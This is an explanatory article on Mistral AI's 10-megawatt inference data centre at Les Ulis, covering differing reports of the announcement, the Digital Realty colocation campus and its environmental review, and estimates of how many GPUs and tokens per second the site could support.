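# Mistral's Les Ulis data centre

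## What did Mistral announce on 28 May 2026?

Mistral's Les Ulis data centre is a 10-megawatt computing site in the Essonne department, south of Paris. The French AI company Mistral AI announced it on 28 May 2026 as a place to run its finished models for users, and said it would open in the third quarter of that year. Mistral was to rent space for the machines on a campus of Digital Realty, an American data-centre operator. The site is a small part of the 200 megawatts Mistral wants by the end of 2027. It is of interest mainly because European governments and companies are looking for AI that does not depend on American suppliers, and Mistral markets itself as a provider of such AI.

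Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded Mistral in 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind, while Lacroix and Lample, who run technology and science respectively, were researchers at Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The company develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and is best known for releasing them with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it, but the larger American companies mostly keep theirs private.

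Mistral's customers are mainly businesses and governments. Its first customer was the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023, when Mistral had 15 employees; by May 2026 it had 1,000 and was working with the governments of France, Luxembourg, Singapore, Morocco, Greece and Slovakia, as VentureBeat (2026) reported. It was aiming for €1 billion of revenue in 2026, up from €200 million in 2025. At the time of the announcement, Mistral was valued at €11.7 billion, based on a September 2025 round in which it raised €1.7 billion, led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025). Another round in September 2026 raised the valuation above €21 billion.

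### Megawatts, chips and rented space

A data centre is a building that powers, cools, connects and guards computers. The industry usually measures one by its electricity supply, since power tends to limit how many machines the building can hold. The unit is the megawatt of IT power, which is one million watts available to the computers, excluding power used for cooling or lost in the wiring. Desmarais (2026), in *Europe needs AI cloud infrastructure*, put Mistral's first site near Paris at 44 megawatts, one and a half times what a traditional data centre uses. By that comparison, a traditional data centre draws about 29 megawatts, and Les Ulis would draw about a third of that.

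Most of the power in an AI data centre goes to GPUs, chips first designed to draw computer graphics. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of language models. The American company Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that large models run on.

AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. In training, the company passes enormous amounts of text through a model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and because those GPUs constantly exchange results, they need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The model produces each answer one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. One request needs far fewer GPUs than a training run, but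 requests keep coming for as long as the product has users. They are also getting longer. Lample told the audience on 28 May that AI agents, which work through many steps in the background, use far more tokens than earlier products did.

An inference site can therefore be smaller than a training site and in a different location. Placing it near users reduces delay. Mistral had been training models at its first French site, in Bruyères-le-Châtel, since early 2026, and intended Les Ulis for inference only.

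Mistral is using colocation at Les Ulis, although its own announcement did not say so. In colocation, a company installs its own machines in someone else's building and rents the powered and cooled space. It chooses the hardware and what runs on it, but depends on the landlord's building, power and cooling. An AI company without its own data centre can also rent GPUs from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which supplies the building, the machines and much of the software.

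### The announcement and its reasons

Mistral presented the site at its AI Now Summit, a one-day event at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris and the first conference the company had organised itself. The three founders gave the opening address. VentureBeat, which published the fullest report of the event, places it on a Wednesday, but 28 May was a Thursday, the day also given in CNews' *Sommet de l'IA* (2026).

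Les Ulis was a minor item on the programme. Mistral gave more attention to a set of AI tools for industrial engineering, with Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners, and to the relaunch of its chatbot Le Chat as Vibe, an agent for office work and programming. On the same day, the French electricity company EDF (2026) announced a five-year agreement with Mistral on AI for nuclear engineering and maintenance. News agencies led with Mensch's reply to Pope Leo's criticism of military AI and covered the data centre lower in their reports.

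The primary source on the site is Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), a company blog post summarising the day's news. Its two sentences on Les Ulis describe a new 10-megawatt inference facility and give the opening date and the reasons for the site. Mistral says the site will "address compute supply chain risks" by giving the company direct control over capacity, and will bring greater security and transparency "as training and inference hardware converge".

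Lacroix said on stage that computing capacity was getting scarcer and that Mistral was developing data centres to secure it for its customers as well as for itself. He called scarcity a real worry for the company, according to Journal du Net's *A son premier sommet, Mistral se mue en full-stack AI company*. A firm that serves its models from rented cloud machines depends on how much capacity the cloud company will sell it and at what price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI platforms that compete with Mistral's. When capacity runs short, the firm's own customers get slow answers or limits on use. Ten megawatts reserved for Mistral's machines would reduce that supply risk, but Mistral would still have to obtain the GPUs, and a chip shortage would also affect Les Ulis.

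Mistral was vaguer about security. Mensch spoke at the summit of offering European customers tokens that are truly secure and produced in Europe, which suggests that the concern is where customers' data goes and how many outside companies handle it. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), published in August, states that most of the company's customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments, and that some need additional capacity that Mistral provides and operates. It does not mention Les Ulis, but it describes the sort of demand that an inference site could meet.

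Mistral did not explain its remark about converging hardware. It probably meant that companies increasingly use the same large GPU systems for training and inference, whereas they could once serve a model on more modest machines than they had trained it on. If so, the remark relates to the point about supply, because inference then competes with training for the same scarce equipment, and a company that has secured machines only for training may run short when customers arrive.

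Patience (2026), in *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*, saw the site as part of a continuing shift in Mistral's business. The company has trained and licensed models while relying on cloud providers for inference, and is now taking control of more of the infrastructure itself. Patience is an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, which discloses that it works with many technology companies. Patience argued that the shift matters to customers in regulated industries, who want predictable availability and response times and want to know for certain where their data is stored. The argument is reasonable, but Patience also describes the infrastructure as "owned", which at Les Ulis can be true of the machines at most.

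### Three descriptions of one site

Mistral, its landlord Digital Realty and Reuters each described the project differently on 28 May. Digital Realty's description is in a press release (Digital Realty, 2026). Reuters published several versions of its story that day. The two relevant here are an early bulletin, *Mistral defends AI use in warfare, rebuts Pope criticism* (Howcroft, 2026), and the longer story that replaced it, *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use* (Reuters, 2026).

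| Account | What is to happen | Purpose given | Timing given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | A "new 10 MW facility" opens at Les Ulis | Inference only | Opens in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Digital Realty | It will "host" a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus | Expanding Mistral's AI services, close to business customers | None |
| Howcroft, early bulletin | Mistral has "plans for" a new data centre with 10 MW of computing power | None | Opens in the third quarter of 2026 |
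| Reuters, longer story | Mistral "would build" a data centre with 10 MW of computing power | Mistral's own needs, and rental to other AI labs | Opens in the second half of 2026 |

The verb "build" came in with the rewriting and misleadingly suggests construction work. A later version of the Reuters story, printed in RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026), went further and said Mistral would build the data centre in the second half of 2026, which was when it was expected to open. The same sentence appears in Oman Observer's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*.

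Digital Realty's account is more precise. Its release does not name Les Ulis, but the size and date match Mistral's announcement. *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026), by the data-centre analyst firm Structure Research, makes the connection explicit. It reports that Mistral is "taking down" 10 megawatts for inference at the Paris South campus in Les Ulis, a trade term for a tenant taking space and power from an operator. The timetable also fits a tenancy. The third quarter ends about four months after the announcement, which is a plausible time for installing machines in space that already has power and cooling, but a very short time for building a data centre.

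Mistral's word "facility" is defensible, since the cluster is new and Mistral will run it. But Mistral did not name a landlord, and it presented "direct control over capacity" as the site's main benefit, although another company controls the building. Digital Realty instead stressed fast connections and closeness to the thousands of businesses that already use its network.

The figure of 10 megawatts probably refers to IT power. Mistral used it for the facility, which could have meant the building's whole supply, including cooling, but Digital Realty used it for the compute cluster and Reuters for computing power.

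Reuters' longer story contains a second error, which matters more to anyone adding up Mistral's capacity. It describes Les Ulis as complementing "existing facilities in Sweden and France". Howcroft was more careful in the earlier bulletin, writing only that Mistral had already announced the other two sites. The Swedish site, at Borlänge, was not open in May 2026. EcoDataCenter (2026) scheduled its opening for 2027 when Mistral and its Swedish partner presented the project that February. The French site was only partly online, according to Journal du Net, which expected it to be fully working by the end of the summer. On the day of the announcement, Mistral therefore had one of the three sites in partial operation and two not yet open.

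The opening date of Les Ulis was also misreported. Techzine's *Mistral expands from AI models to industry and infrastructure* says the inference site will open "next year", which would mean 2027. The article draws on VentureBeat's report, which gave the third quarter of 2026, as Mistral did.

### What the companies left out

Neither Mistral nor Digital Realty disclosed which chips the site would use, what it would cost, how long the lease would run or which customers it would serve. Mistral had disclosed more about its other projects. It and EcoDataCenter had announced a €1.2 billion investment in Borlänge and said the site would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of chips. Patience cited 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the first French site.

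Without knowing the type of chip, nobody outside the companies can say how many GPUs 10 megawatts will power, and any estimate of the site's output has to assume particular hardware. The undisclosed length of the lease matters to Mistral's central claim, because a tenant controls its capacity only while the contract lasts. The only sum that news reports attached to Les Ulis was the €4 billion for Mistral's whole infrastructure programme, and they didn't say how much of it was for this site.

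It is perhaps less surprising that Mistral named no customers for the data centre, since an inference site can serve many users at once and need not belong to any of them. Mistral named Airbus, BMW and ASML that day as partners for its engineering tools, but did not connect any of them with the data centre. Reuters reported that capacity would go partly to Mistral itself and partly to other AI labs, but that sentence directly follows the targets for 2027 and 2030, and it is unclear whether it describes Les Ulis or the whole programme.

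## Whose site is it, and how does it affect its surroundings?

Mistral and its landlord, Digital Realty, disclosed little about the cluster, but public records describe the campus around it in some detail because Digital Realty had to submit an environmental file before building. Digital Realty operates 17 data centres in France, 13 of them in the Paris region. Its French head, Fabrice Coquio, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies on 12 May 2026, sixteen days before the Mistral announcement. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Fabrice Coquio* (2026), puts the IT power under contract at about 250 megawatts, including a little over 200 around Paris. Mistral's 10 megawatts would be about 5% of the Paris total. The company Coquio heads is French and subject to French law, although its parent is American.

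### Two buildings beside the motorway

The campus is in the Courtabœuf business park, about 18 kilometres south of Paris, next to the A10 motorway. The fullest account of the project is *Création de deux centres de données, Les Ulis (91)* (2021), an opinion by Autorité environnementale, the national body that reviews developers' environmental impact studies. Its opinions assess how well a developer has examined and reduced a project's effects, and take no position on whether the project should go ahead. The authority adopted this opinion on 9 December 2021, when the site was still farmland and woods.

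Digital Realty planned two buildings on 15.7 hectares. The larger would have 60 megawatts of IT power in 20 computer halls, and the smaller 36 megawatts in 12 halls. Underground cables 2.3 and 1.8 kilometres long would connect the site to two existing 225,000-volt overhead lines near the Villejust substation. One line would normally supply the site, and the other would be a reserve.

If both failed, batteries would carry the load until diesel generators started. The plan had 64 generators, 56 to supply the site and eight spares, with 2,710 cubic metres of fuel oil. On the roofs, 128 chillers would cool the water that takes heat out of the halls, using outside air directly when the weather was cold enough.

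The campus is somewhat smaller than planned, according to published figures. *Les Ulis Data Centre*, a project page by the structural engineers Terrell Group, gives a total of 80 megawatts for the two buildings, which Digital Realty calls PAR13 and PAR14. Digital Realty's *Paris PAR13* lists PAR13's floor area as 21,655 square metres, almost exactly that of the smaller building in the 2021 plan.

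| Building | Plan reviewed in 2021 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (PAR13) | 36 MW, 12 halls, 21,700 m² | 30 MW, 21,655 m² |
| Larger (PAR14) | 60 MW, 20 halls, 35,800 m² | 50 MW, about 32,300 m² |
| Both | 96 MW, 32 halls, 57,500 m² | 80 MW, 54,000 m² |

The area for PAR14 is Terrell Group's total minus the area for PAR13. Both later power figures are exactly five-sixths of the planned ones, which suggests that the company changed the rating of the whole design rather than just dropping a few halls. Terrell Group does not explain the difference.

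Neither company has said which building Mistral is using, but PAR13 is more likely. Data Center Map's *14 Rue de l'Orme à Moineaux (PAR13)*, an entry in an industry directory, dates the building's opening to July 2024. In August 2026, Data Center Map's *14 Rue de l'Orme à Moineaux (PAR14)* still listed the larger building as planned. Directories can lag behind construction, and this one has at least one obvious mistake, since its history of PAR13 mentions a former silo in Marseille. Terrell Group dates the completion of the whole campus to 2023–2025, so PAR14 may have been further along than the directory suggests.

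According to Data Center Dynamics' *Equans delivers second phase of PAR13 data center to Digital Realty*, the building had 20 megawatts of IT capacity once the contractor Equans had finished the second phase. If its final capacity is 30 megawatts, the 10 still to be added match the size of Mistral's cluster. That may be a coincidence, and Mistral could equally have taken half of the finished space.

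### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

Coquio told the Assemblée nationale that Digital Realty contracts for power with the distribution company Enedis, or with the transmission operator RTE when a building or campus needs more than 40 megawatts. It uses part of this power to run the building and sells the rest to its colocation customers as IT power.

The landlord provides the shell, electrical equipment, cooling, guards and connections to telecoms networks. Coquio says the plant rooms take up about as much of a typical building as the customers' space. At Les Ulis, the landlord designed power and cooling with one more unit than the load requires (N+1), so that a unit can fail or undergo maintenance without stopping the customers' machines. Digital Realty's *PAR13*, the data sheet for the building, also lists a contractual commitment to 99.999% availability, which allows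 about five minutes of interruption a year, and generator fuel for 72 hours at full load.

Digital Realty told the environmental authority's rapporteurs that equipment in the halls would remain the customers' property. Coquio testified that the company supplies neither hardware nor software and does not work on its customers' machines. A customer can rent a single rack, a locked cage or a private room. At 10 megawatts, Mistral presumably has at least one room to itself, but neither company has described the layout.

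Mistral's staff can enter the data centre. Coquio said, roughly, "When they are with us, our clients are at home." Customers need temporary or permanent authorisation to enter. They bring in their own maintenance contractors, and some keep a team permanently on site or post their own guard. At PAR13 everyone also passes the landlord's controls, including access cards, security airlocks and biometric checks. The building's data sheet also lists a "remote hands" service, in which the landlord's technicians carry out physical tasks for a customer. This is compatible with Coquio's testimony if the technicians touch the machines only on request, but it means the separation between landlord and equipment depends partly on whether a tenant buys the service.

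Digital Realty meters every circuit breaker of every rack and bills each customer monthly, so it knows how much electricity Mistral is using and when. Coquio said the company does not know what is on its customers' machines and does not always know which machines they have. He was describing its general practice, and the Mistral contract is not public. Digital Realty's control of the power and cooling limits the "direct control over capacity" that Mistral advertised. Coquio told the deputies that if he pulled the plug or stopped the cooling, not much would still work.

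Coquio contrasted this shared model with "AI factories" built for a single customer. Some of his Paris buildings house as many as 150 companies, and he said that sharing smooths out demand for electricity and leaves the operator less exposed if one customer defaults. Customers can also connect to each other inside the building without using the public internet, which could help Mistral if companies that want its models already have machines on the campus or in another Digital Realty building.

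### Opening in months, and cooling dense racks

The landlord, Digital Realty, had finished most of the slow work before Mistral arrived. The prefect of the Paris region, whose approval large data centres need, turned back a first version of the project in May 2020 and accepted a revised one that August. The opinion followed in December 2021. Digital Realty planned to open at the end of 2023, but the directory's date for PAR13 is July 2024, almost four years after the prefect's approval. A tenant that takes finished space avoids buying land, getting permits, building and waiting for a grid connection, but it still has to bring in racks, connect them to power and cooling, lay the network and test the system. Whether four months is enough for this depends on the supply of chips and on whether the room suits them.

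The condition about the room matters because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and AI systems use a lot of electricity in a small space. A rack in a current large GPU system can realistically draw 100 kilowatts. If the cooling air warmed by 10 degrees, fans would have to move about 8 cubic metres of it through the rack every second to remove that heat. With the same temperature rise, about 2.4 litres of water per second would be enough, since water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Operators therefore pipe liquid to plates mounted on the hottest chips and cool the remaining components with air.

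Digital Realty's May announcement mentions high-density computing and advanced cooling at the Paris South campus but does not specify the type of cooling. The PAR13 data sheet describes a more conventional building, with high-density power available, redundant air conditioning and racks arranged so that hot exhaust air stays in enclosed aisles. The company announced direct liquid cooling for dense computing at La Courneuve, north of Paris (Digital Realty, 2023), and in April 2026 it opened a building in Japan that combines liquid and air cooling for new GPUs (Digital Realty, 2026). A similar mixture is likely at Les Ulis. If the room did not already have pipework for liquid cooling, fitting it could well have taken longer than installing the computers.

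Liquid cooling can use little water. In the usual system, which Coquio compared to a refrigerator, water reaches the machines at 20 to 25 degrees and leaves at about 29, then chillers cool it for reuse. Almost all of the company's Paris and Marseille sites work this way. The planned water use for the whole Les Ulis campus was 2,000 cubic metres a year, for washrooms, safety systems and some humidifying of the chillers. One Paris building, which Coquio did not name, used 20,000 cubic metres in 2025 because a noise limit forces the operator to stop some fans in hot weather and spray water instead.

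### The electricity behind 10 megawatts

At full load all year, 10 megawatts of computers would use 87.6 gigawatt-hours (10 megawatts × 8,760 hours). That is an upper limit for the computers, since users' requests rise and fall, although Coquio observed that customers who have paid for capacity have a strong incentive to use it. Mistral would have an eighth of the campus's 80 megawatts, and a third of PAR13's capacity if the cluster is there.

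Cooling and electrical losses add to the computers' electricity use. The industry measures this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a building uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Digital Realty's French business, then still trading as Interxion, claimed a PUE of about 1.24 in a reply to environmental reviewers. *Les data centers* (2023), a review of data-centre projects by the regional environmental authority, MRAe Île-de-France, quotes the figure without tying it to a named site. At a PUE of 1.24, Mistral's cluster would account for about 109 gigawatt-hours a year.

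The national authority's opinion attributes 40% of consumption to cooling the halls, which implies much higher figures, a PUE of at least 1.67 and about 146 gigawatt-hours for Mistral. The opinion does not show where the 40% comes from, and the impact study gave neither the expected power draw nor the annual consumption. A new building that uses outside air in winter probably comes closer to the operator's figure. Even the higher estimate is about 1% of the 13 terawatt-hours that MRAe Île-de-France gives for all French data centres.

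The authority complained that the developer, Digital Realty, had treated energy as a minor issue and examined only one way of cooling. It wanted a comparison with groundwater cooling and cooling towers. Digital Realty had offered enclosed aisles, outside-air cooling and monitoring of consumption, all of which reduce waste, but these measures do not show whether another system would have used less energy.

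### Farmland and woodland

About 10 hectares of the site were farmland and 5.6 hectares were wooded. Digital Realty planned to seal about 7 hectares under buildings, roads and technical areas and to keep 55% of the land green. The Autorité environnementale objected mainly to the choice of site. French planning policy favours derelict land and unfinished business parks over fields, and the developer had not shown that it had seriously looked for either. The only alternative in its file was at Lisses, also farmland and forest, where a competitor was already planning a data centre.

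Surveyors had found 33 protected bird species and four bat species on the site, including the common noctule, a bat whose conservation is a high priority in the region. Digital Realty promised to preserve all the wetland and part of the woods, and to replace the half hectare of woodland and 0.3 hectares of thicket that would be lost with about twice that area elsewhere on the site. The authority pointed out that the new habitat would come two years after the old was destroyed, and that the law allows a developer to destroy the habitat of protected species only for imperative reasons of major public interest.

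The company defended the location on technical and economic grounds, citing closeness to customers, high-voltage lines and fibre networks. These are real advantages, and they explain why it wanted Courtabœuf, but they do not show that it needed this field. The company had also reduced the project from three buildings to two. Coquio told the deputies in 2026 that the company had built only on derelict land in Marseille, and presented reusing such land as a strength of the industry. Les Ulis is a counterexample, because the site was a field. The regional prefect applied a stricter standard to Amazon in April 2021, refusing a data centre at Brétigny-sur-Orge, also in the Essonne, partly because it would have built over almost 10 hectares without any analysis of vacant sites.

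### Generators and nitrogen dioxide

The authority's most detailed criticism concerned the generators. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice found that France had breached its air-quality obligations on nitrogen dioxide in areas including Paris. The average concentration at Les Ulis in 2018 was 25 micrograms per cubic metre, below the legal limit of 40 but above the World Health Organization's 2021 guideline of 10. The authority thought that levels beside the motorway could be well above the town's average. The nearest homes are 100 to 150 metres from the site, and a crèche is 120 metres away.

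In normal operation the generators run only for tests, about 20 hours a year each, and add only 0.75 micrograms of nitrogen oxides to the annual average. During a power cut, with 56 engines running, the campus would emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxide per hour as the Paris-Saclay agglomeration does on average, and a tenth as much as the Paris region. The exhaust would contain 3,168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre, against a limit of 190 in the EU directive on medium combustion plants. That limit does not apply to the campus, because the directive sets no emission standard for engines that run less than 500 hours a year. The stricter directive on industrial emissions does not apply either, because each engine is below its threshold of 15 megawatts.

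The developer modelled power cuts of about three and a half minutes and one hour and found no risk to health, although it had sized the generators' fuel tanks for 72 hours. It added the generators' fumes to average background pollution, even though weather that traps those fumes would also trap fumes from traffic. It also left out the neighbouring data centres, whose generators would probably start at the same time. Even so, its model showed concentrations above the hourly limit of 200 micrograms in some inhabited areas once the engines ran for more than an hour. The law permits 18 hours above that limit each year. The authority thought a three-day cut would probably push levels above the limit across a much larger area, possibly for more than 24 hours, and questioned whether the project was compatible with air-quality rules.

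How much this matters depends on how often long cuts happen. Logistics Capital Partners, the developer of another data centre in the Essonne, argued that they are extremely rare, since RTE's customers lost supply for an average of about three minutes in 2020. MRAe Île-de-France replied that a data centre in Les Ulis ran on its generators for 270 hours, more than eleven days, after a fire in November 2020. That data centre was not Digital Realty's campus, which did not yet exist, and a fire at one site need not affect the others. But the case shows that average grid reliability is a poor guide to the worst case, because equipment on the customer's side of the connection can fail too.

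Digital Realty told the rapporteurs it intended to replace fuel oil with hydrotreated vegetable oil. That would cut fossil carbon emissions but do little about nitrogen oxides, which form mostly from nitrogen in the air at high combustion temperatures. The authority had asked the company to study exhaust treatment and fewer, taller chimneys, which address nitrogen oxides more directly. It had also asked about running at reduced power during an outage. An AI company that can send requests to another site might reduce power more easily than a bank or a hospital, although Mistral has not said it would.

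### Heat without a taker

Autorité environnementale estimated that the campus would release about 50 megawatts of heat into the air. The prefect had rejected the first version of the project because it made no provision for reusing this heat, and approved the second because it did. The impact study then concluded that reuse was impossible. The water would leave the building at about 30 degrees, too cool for the nearby district-heating network, and the developer calculated that warming it with heat pumps would take too much electricity. The authority noted that a law of 15 November 2021 now required operators to use such heat, and called on the companies, the local authorities and the state to start talks at once.

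Interxion replied that its talks with the operator of the nearest heating network had not produced an arrangement that worked technically and economically. It promised free heat to anyone who could use it, but admitted that it had found no solution. The landlord is not solely responsible for this failure. The Paris-Saclay agglomeration's climate plan calls for recovering more heat from data centres, yet the authority observed that neither local governments nor neighbouring businesses had taken up the offer. Colt, whose data centre is nearby, reported the same difficulty. Its 31-degree water would suit a swimming pool, but a heating network needs about 60 degrees.

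Heat recovery has gone further at sites near a suitable network. At Dugny, north of Paris, Digital Realty's planned data centre should be able to feed heat into a nearby geothermal plant, and in Marseille Coquio expects a local heating and cooling network to take heat from the port buildings within two years. At Courtabœuf, the regional authorities have continued to ask for heat recovery. In March 2023, MRAe (2023) asked the developer of a data centre project at neighbouring Villebon-sur-Yvette to specify how it would use its heat as the law requires. The same month, the prefect approved another data centre at Les Ulis, of 30,940 square metres, without any guarantee of heat recovery.

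Neither company mentioned heat when it announced Mistral's cluster. Direct liquid cooling can deliver warmer water than air cooling does, because liquid can cool a chip at a higher temperature than room air can. This might make heat from a dense AI cluster easier to reuse, but someone would still have to pay for the pipes, and there would have to be demand for the heat in summer.

### Carbon, and the machines nobody counted

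The developer put the campus's greenhouse-gas emissions at about 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. This covered generator test runs and leaks of refrigerant from the chillers and insulating gas from the substations, but not grid electricity, by far the largest item in normal operation. The authority estimated that the electricity would add 26,000 tonnes a year for an average draw of 50 megawatts, using the 2020 average carbon content of French power, 60 grams per kilowatt-hour. It added about 60,000 tonnes for construction. On the same basis, the electricity for Mistral's computers alone would account for about 5,300 tonnes a year at full load, more than the developer had declared for the entire campus.

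Coquio testified that Digital Realty has bought only renewable energy in France since 2014 and offsets all its direct emissions and those from the energy it buys. The PAR13 data sheet specifies guarantees of origin from French renewable sources. A guarantee of origin certifies that a producer somewhere fed a given amount of renewable electricity into the grid. The buyer can legitimately count that electricity as renewable in its carbon accounts, but the campus still draws whatever mix is on the grid at that moment, and the certificate alone does not show that anyone built a new wind or solar farm because of it. The authority's estimate and the company's claim concern different things, so both can be correct.

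The impact study also left out the servers, which customers replace every few years and which contain rare and sometimes toxic materials, although it counted the landlord's office waste and used batteries. The authority insisted that the computer halls are legally part of the project. It recommended that the landlord write obligations on waste and recycling into its contracts with tenants. The division of labour in colocation causes a problem here, because the landlord files the environmental study before it knows its tenants, and a tenant moving into a finished building announces only its computers. Interxion promised to update the study in line with the recommendations. It is not publicly known whether Mistral's contract covers old GPUs.

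### Noise, fire and local objections

The buildings are 20 metres high and the generator chimneys 27.6 metres, and the authority expected them to have a marked effect on the view despite planted banks. Modelled noise stayed within legal limits except at one point to the north-east, where it exceeded the daytime limit by one decibel. The developer considered that insignificant given the margin of error. Silencers, banks and roof parapets should dampen the sound, although the simulation included only eight running generators, as in a test, and chillers at 75% power.

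The authority objected that the developer had estimated the fire danger from one generator or one battery room at a time, even though the chance of an accident grows with their number. The plan had 64 generators and 482 batteries. The authority also asked what toxic substances a fire in the computer halls might release. The planned protections include fire walls, smoke detection and water mist.

The objections on record come mainly from public authorities. At Coquio's hearing, the deputies raised the dispute over data centres in Marseille, but nobody mentioned Les Ulis. They also pressed him on how a data centre benefits its area after construction. He pointed to about 600 jobs in Marseille over ten years, most of them with contractors. For Les Ulis, the expected average in the 2021 file was 50 people on site across both buildings, and Mistral has not announced any jobs there.

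## How much AI can a 10-megawatt site run?

Ten megawatts would probably power between 3,100 and 5,100 of Nvidia's current large GPUs. If they ran a big open model at a comfortable speed for chat, they could generate roughly 11 to 18 million tokens a second, enough for a few hundred thousand to two million people to chat at the same time. Each agent needs much more computing power than a chat user, and the site might serve between several thousand and nearly 300,000 agents. These figures are all estimates. Mistral has not named the chips at Les Ulis, and the underlying measurements come from well-tuned systems under full load.

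### From megawatts to GPUs

The most likely chip is Nvidia's GB300. Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the product page for its computing business, lists GB200, GB300 and B300 GPUs, and the GB300 is the one Mistral bought in bulk for its training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and draws 1.4 kilowatts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU*.

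Nvidia sells the chip in a rack called the GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one machine. The GPUs alone would draw about 101 kilowatts. Lenovo, which sells a version built to Nvidia's reference design, rates the whole rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. About 11 of the remaining 34 kilowatts go to 36 ordinary processors, and the rest to switches, network cards, storage and fans. *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a summary by the reseller ServerSimply, gives 132 to 140 kilowatts for Supermicro's version.

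A 10-megawatt site can power 71 racks at 140 kilowatts each, or about 5,100 GPUs. An operator that reserved enough power for every rack to peak at once could install only 64 racks, or 4,600 GPUs. The 5,100 figure is an upper limit because it leaves no electricity for anything except GPU racks.

Mistral's own figures for Bruyères-le-Châtel give a lower count. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reported that 13,800 GB300s would bring the site's IT power to 44 megawatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. At the same ratio, Les Ulis would hold about 3,100 GPUs.

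Several things could account for the difference. A working site needs a network between the racks, storage for models and data, and ordinary servers that check users' accounts and direct their requests. It also needs pumps for the coolant and some spare power. The building's chillers should not count towards IT power, but if Mistral's 44 megawatts includes some cooling, that would also raise the figure per GPU.

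These items probably don't explain the whole gap. The 13,800 GPUs would fill 192 racks drawing about 26 megawatts, leaving 18 megawatts for everything else. Some of that probably powers other GPUs, since Mistral AI says GB200 racks arrived in July 2025, five months before the first GB300s. Laurent pointed out that Mistral had not said what share of the 44 megawatts the GB300s would take.

NVIDIA puts the first site at 18,000 GB200 "systems", which is possible at this power only if a system means a single GPU, with 2.4 kilowatts for each. The 18,000 and the 13,800 GPUs can't all be running within 44 megawatts, since that would leave less than 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU and nothing for the rest of the rack. One of the counts may describe an earlier plan.

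The chip research firm SemiAnalysis publishes the GB300's output both per GPU and per megawatt, which allows a further check. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.12 kilowatts per GPU.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per GPU | GPUs in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, 13,800 GB300s in 44 MW | 3.2 kW | about 3,100 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, 18,000 GB200s in 44 MW | 2.4 kW | about 4,100 |
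| SemiAnalysis' benchmark figures | 2.1 kW | about 4,700 |
| GB300 racks of 140 kW and nothing else | 1.9 kW | about 5,100 |

A GPU count above 4,000 seems more likely than one near 3,100, because the lowest estimate probably includes power used by machines other than the GB300s. Either way, the installation would be physically small, with 43 to 71 GPU racks plus supporting equipment.

### What happens when a user sends a prompt

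A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the GPUs' arithmetic units busy. It also stores intermediate results for each token, known as the KV cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the prompt for every token of the answer.

The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the GPUs read the weights they need and the conversation's cache from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Decoding speed therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

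SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* use GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If each weight takes 4 bits, the GPUs must read about 21 gigabytes per token. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, so in theory one user could receive about 3,000 tokens a second. The fastest conventional system in the firm's tests with 8,000-token prompts reached 181 tokens a second. The GPUs lose most of the time starting and synchronising thousands of small operations, which faster memory does not speed up.

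Reading 21 gigabytes to write one token for one person is also wasteful. Operators therefore use batching, in which the GPUs process many users' requests together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Total output rises, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one configuration SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200. Any figure for a data centre's output is therefore meaningful only at a stated response speed.

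Memory capacity limits the size of a batch. Mistral Large 3, an open model that Mistral released in late 2025, has 675 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take about 340 gigabytes, more than one GB300 holds. Operators spread a model over several GPUs both to fit it in and to leave room for users' caches. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that an eight-GPU B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger Chinese model, had room for about 43 million tokens of cache. A B200 server, whose GPUs have less memory, had room for 22 million. When the cache overflows, the server must fetch old results from slower memory or compute them again.

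Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so large operators increasingly run them on separate GPUs. NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that this raised output per GPU by 47% on a large Llama model. SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that do it in production. Mistral could divide the racks at Les Ulis this way and adjust the split as demand shifts.

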